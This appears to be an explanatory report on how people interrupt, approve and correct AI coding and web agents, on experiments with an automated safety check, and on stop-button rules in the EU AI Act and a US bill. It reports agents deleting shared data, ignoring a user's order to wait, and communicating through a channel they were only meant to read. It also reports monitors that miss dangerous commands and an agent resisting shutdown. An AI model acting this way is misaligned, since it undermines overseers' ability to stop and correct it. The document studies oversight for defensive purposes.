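|---|---|
| To add technical context or correct the agent | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but many were ordinary collaboration. The rise from 5% to 9% is therefore decent evidence that experienced users stay involved, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

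Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most of these questions had little to do with danger. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of the stops were to ask for approval or confirmation.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found the opposite. Users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (3.0% to 3.2%). The study grouped sessions by how people were coding, not by how hard the task was, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they make it risky to assume that the agent will usually ask before the user has to interrupt.

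### Approving without looking

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe and useful.

Other figures suggest that many people find the prompts a burden. By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This fits earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). With AI agents, this is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research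 Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, call it a core weakness of approval prompts.

Even an attentive user may not be able to answer a prompt well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that she has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task she set. The prompt often doesn't help her judge either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in that file.

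Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes once per task and describes the work in terms the user can judge. Users also reject a plan to request changes, so many of these rejections probably had nothing to do with danger. Still, the programmer with the old branches is more likely to object to "delete 14 branches from the shared server" in a plan than to the equivalent command in her fortieth prompt of the day.

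A prompt can also let a person change the details of an action before it runs, instead of only approving or rejecting it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has an option for this called return of control. With a similar option, the programmer could take the shared branches off the list and let the rest of the clean-up continue.

### An experiment with planted commands

To compare people with its automated check, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran its check on the same commands.

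The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands the check wrongly allowed, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. A company therefore can't assume that a person clicking through prompts will catch the check's mistakes.

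The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment for each planted command at random. If it didn't, some of the decline might reflect differences between the testers who saw a planted command early and those who saw one late.

The study's conditions probably led the testers to catch fewer threats than they would at work. They were in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in it could do real damage. They were also paid to complete a session rather than to protect a company's database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the large gap between 13.6% and 89%, but 13.6% is a poor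 estimate of how often an engineer would catch a threat to her own work.

Anthropic also designed the comparison, sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer. In an earlier Anthropic test with less favorable results, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in the company's internal sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote then that the check was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

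Data from real work support the experiment's result, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the check. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose which mode to work in.

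Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, and would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

### What is left for the user

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most of the riskier actions. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By November it was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

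The user sees a notification when the check blocks an action, and can review recent blocks and overrule them. She gets no notice when the check wrongly allows an action, so the mistakes she most needs to catch look like ordinary progress. A record of what each action changed would make these mistakes easier to spot. An entry such as "Deleted 14 branches from the shared server" should alarm her more than the command that did it, especially if Claude Code displays such changes separately from hundreds of routine file reads.

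Even then, she may see it too late, because few people will watch every minute of a long run. In early January 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the figures from February may overstate how often it now pauses for the user. Anthropic said that month that stops started by the agent were an important kind of oversight.

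She can make up for some of this by objecting in advance. If she writes "don't push", the check should block the agent from uploading code until she lifts the ban. But the check rereads the conversation each time, and compaction can remove her message. Yue blamed compaction when her own agent failed to wait. A deny rule in the settings stays in force because the harness enforces it. She can also set a rule that brings back the prompt for only a few kinds of command, such as any change to the shared server, since two prompts a day are much easier to take seriously than 200.

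If all this fails, she may be able to undo the damage. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each of her prompts, and pressing Esc twice opens a menu for going back to one. According to Anthropic, this restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools. It doesn't restore files changed by shell commands, or most files edited by helper agents. It also can't reverse changes on another machine, so the shared branches would stay deleted unless a colleague had copies.

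The check partly complements the checkpoints because it skips ordinary edits inside the project, which are easy to reverse, and focuses on actions that are harder to reverse. But when it misses something, the rewind menu often can't repair it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

Anthropic also learns very little when a user presses Esc. Like a thumbs-down without a comment, the keypress comes with no reason, so the company has to infer one from the conversation. If Claude Code prompted for a reason once the agent had stopped, a programmer who had just interrupted a dangerous command could give it in a few words.

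### When and why people step in

Users who stop an agent often still want the job done. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how people share a task with an agent that uses websites. They asked 20 people, all aged 20 to 30, to complete 20 tasks each. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten themselves. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, highlighted each action before taking it. Participants could let it proceed, pause it, or take over and later hand back control.

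Users stepped in for three main reasons. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself. Sometimes it was doing something they hadn't ruled out but didn't want. For example, people who asked it to buy toothpaste thought about the brand only when they saw what it was choosing. This is hard to prevent with a better first instruction, because users discover what they want by watching. Sometimes they helped the agent with a web page it couldn't handle, or took over to prevent a mistake they might not be able to reverse.

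The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users never intervened. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the job themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and passed control back and forth, while "collaborative" users made brief corrections, usually earlier, and handed the task back. With only 20 participants, the boundaries between these groups are rough. The differences still matter for design, because a takeover user needs to know where the agent left off, and a collaborative user needs the agent to notice what she changed while in control.

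Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments. Their best model was right about 85% of the time, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention, because people left most steps alone. The model correctly predicted eight of the 37 interventions in the test data and raised about eight false alarms.

They nevertheless built a similar model into an agent that asked for help only when it predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the original, but only four of them had used both versions, and the study didn't assign people to versions at random. Prediction may reduce unnecessary prompts, but at this accuracy it can't replace a control that the user can reach at any time, because the agent wouldn't have asked for help at most of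 the moments when people wanted to step in.

### Whether the agent follows the correction

Users correct coding agents far more often than they interrupt them. In *SWE-chat*, they pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a fix once the agent had finished. A mid-task correction is harder for the agent to follow because it has already acted on the original request.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with 165 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, including a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each task so that the user's first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. When the agent was about 60% of the way through, a message added the missing detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the extra condition. The agent continued from where it was, and software checked the result against the final request.

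The table gives the share of tasks that six models completed when the message added a requirement. In the comparison runs, the agent never received the message.

| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

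All six models used the correction, but only the best completed more than half the tasks. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. If an agent hasn't adapted by then, waiting longer seldom helps, so the user might do better to start again or take over.

Corrections to a mistaken request mattered most, since agents almost always failed without them. Opus 4.5 completed more than half of these tasks when corrected. Withdrawing a condition made less difference, because agents often reached the right result while still following it.

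The experiment doesn't show how many of the failures the interruption caused, because some tasks may have been too hard anyway. Running the same tasks with the complete request from the start would help to separate the two causes. The models date from 2025, and their successors are much more capable. Zou and colleagues used Opus 4.5 to write the requests and messages, which may have given that model an advantage, although they reviewed every message themselves.

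In a separate test, agents received up to three messages, each with information they needed. Opus 4.5 completed 21% of the tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three, so giving a correction in stages can work. DeepSeek's success rate fell slightly after the third message. The researchers take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference was only one task.

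A correction can appear to work and still fail. In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. An agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" box, and so report times for the wrong journey. A successful agent changed the box and recalculated the route before answering.

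The programmer could face the same problem after she presses Esc and types "only the local ones". The agent may agree and delete only local branches from then on, without mentioning the six it has already removed from the server. The harness could reduce this risk by having the agent list what it did under the old request before it continues. She could then decide what to restore while her colleagues still have copies.

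## The stop control in the EU AI Act

Anthropic can change what Esc does in Claude Code with any update, because the key is only a product feature. The EU's AI Act will require some other AI systems to have a way to stop them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, assigns people to do this. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the article.

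These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so software that ranks documents may need a much simpler stop than software that helps run a power grid. The provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use.

High-risk systems are either stand-alone systems in certain areas or AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to National Law Review, the areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Summer Yue's email agent would probably not count as high-risk. Neither would a general chatbot that tells a nurse where to put an electrode, though software sold as a medical device might.

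Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed the date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment also postponed the date for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and unprepared national authorities made compliance more of a burden than expected.

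The amendment also changed which products are covered. A part of a product now counts as a "safety component" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature meant only for convenience or automation doesn't count, so how the provider describes a product can affect whether it needs a stop. Machinery has mostly moved out of the high-risk rules, but the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

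### Who can press the button

If an employer uses software to score job applicants, the overseer who can press the stop button might be a recruiter. An applicant who thinks the software has misjudged her can't press it, and neither can a regulator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems handle interruption, points out that the Act gives public authorities no power over the button. Authorities can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but they have to evaluate the system first, and the company may then have up to 15 working days to comply.

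The deployer must act sooner. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authority. But the provider writes those instructions, and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find such risks.

The rejected applicant has a right to information but no right to stop the system. The employer must tell her that it used a high-risk system on her and, if she asks, clearly explain the system's role in the decision. She can also complain to the national authority if she thinks someone has broken the Act. The authority only has to take her complaint "into account", whereas someone who sends a legal notice about an illegal picture gets a decision.

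Perez thinks it is right not to give the affected person a stop button, because someone who has lost out on a loan or a grade wants the decision reconsidered, not the software halted for everyone. This is a good argument against giving every applicant a stop button, but an explanation doesn't get the decision reconsidered either. From January 2027, Colorado will go a little further by letting people request human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

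### What counts as a safe state

The Act doesn't define a safe state or say how a system should reach one. This hardly matters for the recruitment software, because it scores each application separately and a stop leaves nothing half-finished. Suppose it has scored 250 of 400 applications when the recruiter notices that it marks down anyone who took time off to care for a child. She can stop it, and someone can read the other 150 by hand. She still has to set aside the 250 scores, which her power to disregard the output allows her to do. If the software has already emailed rejections, she also has to write to those applicants.

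An agent that makes bank transfers is harder to stop safely. Suppose a company has an agent pay 40 staff €2,500 each. For each payment, the agent instructs the bank and then marks the person as paid in the company's records. The overseer presses stop after the bank accepts the sixteenth payment but before the agent records it.

| What the stop does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Ends everything at once | 16 people have their money but the records show 15, so a restart could pay one person twice |
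| Lets the agent finish the current payment | 16 people have their money, the records are right, and 24 people are waiting |
| Lets the agent finish the batch | All 40 people have their money, even if the overseer wanted to prevent some payments |
| Tries to reverse the payments | The result depends on the bank and the recipients, and some money may not come back |

Finishing the current payment is probably the best default, much as Toyota's assembly line runs on to a fixed position before stopping. But the best choice depends on why she pressed the button. If a fraudster has changed the staff's account numbers, the agent should abandon any payment the bank hasn't yet accepted. If she has only spotted a spelling mistake in the payment reference, stopping halfway needlessly leaves 24 people without their wages. She may need two buttons, one to stop at once and one to finish the current payment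 first.

Payments aren't among the areas listed above, so Article 14 may not cover this agent. The same problem can arise in critical infrastructure, which is listed, if a system is stopped partway through switching homes from one power line to another.

Older industries have dealt for decades with equipment that is dangerous to stop abruptly. A chemical plant that shuts down abruptly can release the gas its operators were trying to contain, so staff shut it down in a set order. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power. Without a standard for AI, each provider has to work out for itself what "safe" means. Such a standard could likewise require providers to state which kind of stop a button performs and what it may leave unfinished.

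### Where someone can interrupt an agent

Different companies may control the model, the harness and the equipment that an agent runs on, so one button may not reach them all. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent:

| Where the stop applies | What it does | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prevents new output | The harness may still carry out earlier instructions | The model's provider |
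| Connections to tools and services | Cuts off a tool, such as access to the bank | The harness may retry or find another route | The deployer |
| The server running the harness | Shuts down the harness | Someone can start it again elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The servers running the model | Prevents the model from answering | The harness keeps running, with some actions already under way | The model's provider |
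| The processors | Withholds computing power | Current export controls cover buying chips, not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Turns off the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be damaged | The utility or data centre |

If the payroll overseer's button stops only the model, the harness may still send payments it has already prepared. She would probably do better to cut off the agent's access to the bank and then shut down the harness. But she may not control the harness if her company rents the agent from another firm. Cutting the power instead could destroy the records of whom the agent has paid.

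None of these stops undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. The sixteen people who received money still have it, no matter where the stop takes effect, and sent emails, placed orders and changes to another company's database also remain. Perez therefore wants the law to require a working stop at each place, as well as plans for containing and repairing the harm when a stop comes too late. Perez's main objection to the term "kill switch" is that it makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when the law must also settle who may stop a system, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

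The list isn't complete. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software that they were only supposed to read. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them.

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, but only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to an AI system in operation. None of the 40 covers the server running the harness, the processors or the power supply.

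### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that would give the government the power that the EU withholds from its authorities. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it, but by then Democrats will control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking leader there.

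The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage.

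| | Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk uses, whatever the system's size | The largest commercial systems |
| Who can order or make a stop | The overseer | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Reason for the stop | The overseer's judgment | A covered incident, if the government orders it |
| Duties at the stop | Reach a safe state | Preserve the model and its data, notify users, and confirm that the company has carried out the order |
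| Status | Law, applying from December 2027 | Bill in committee |

Perez calls this the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The authority could stop a dangerous model everywhere at once, but doing so could also stop payroll agents at thousands of companies, some of them in the middle of a payment. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing the system down or moving the work to a backup. But Perez notes that the bill doesn't specify the order of these steps.

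The bill might also not cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

The bill would give no new control to users who see an agent resist a shutdown. They could tell the company, which would then have 15 days to report the incident to the government.

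### Regulating the interface directly

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, suggest that regulators could require certain controls in user interfaces. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six kinds of feature to regulate. One is a way to transfer control, which includes interruption and takeover. The others are a visible record of what the agent plans and does, user supervision on sensitive sites, rules that users can set, memory they can edit, and a display showing whether the agent's sandbox (an isolated working environment) is intact.

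They argue mainly that a rule about the interface can force companies to change the underlying system. A company can't offer a working stop button unless its harness can stop the agent. Lawmakers already regulate interfaces, for example by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Many companies offer such controls voluntarily because users like them, but could remove them for convenience or because an A/B test favoured a version without them. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT's flattery shows how an A/B test can make a worse product look better.

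Feng and colleagues would start with the features companies have the least reason to offer, such as the sandbox display, so interruption would come later. Yue's experience is a reason to address it earlier, since OpenClaw already had a stop command but her messages didn't trigger it.

### Token buttons and ageing designs

One objection is that companies would add a button to satisfy the law without making it useful. Facebook and Instagram had a legally required form for reporting illegal content, but it was very hard to reach. Even a button that works may go unused. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston and died ten days later. Perez describes how people passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Training doesn't solve this, since pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they are required to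 abandon.

A token stop button can also be worse than none, because it lets a company claim that a person was in control and then blame that person. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that these policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. Approval prompts in Claude Code had the same problem.

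These are strong reasons not to rely on a stop button alone, but weaker reasons not to require one. After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling passengers to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that the campaign helped, but without a button, passengers could not have stopped the escalator.

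Perez's data also suggest that a technical requirement would help with agents in particular. Two language models classified 1,213 AI incidents under Perez's rules, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but missing. Legal authority was lacking in 506 of those, but for agents and for physical harm it was usually the technical means that were lacking. The database records things that went wrong, so it understates how often stops succeed. The legal share is high partly because Perez counted deepfakes as a legal problem. Still, Article 14 addresses the gap Perez found for agents.

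The other objection is that a legally required control might soon become outdated. If lawmakers had required a prompt before every command in early 2026, Anthropic would have had to keep its prompts even after its automated check did better in tests. Feng and colleagues accept that their six features are only a starting point and that interfaces will change. They also want regulators to test the effects on users, in case a rule backfires.

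Article 14 mostly avoids this problem by requiring a result and allowing any "similar procedure" to achieve it. But this flexibility makes it easier to comply by providing only a token button. The American bill instead has Homeland Security revisit its rules every year.

A better rule would specify what the stop must achieve and require a test of it. Feng and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes and outside evaluators could check whether required features work as intended. For the payroll agent, an evaluator could press stop at random moments during a mock batch, then check that no new payment starts and that the company's records match the bank's. The rule could also require the stop to work from any device that can give the agent instructions, which would have let Yue stop her agent from her phone. The test would still apply if a voice command replaced the button. But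 the test has to be written and agreed on first, and late technical standards are one reason the EU postponed Article 14.
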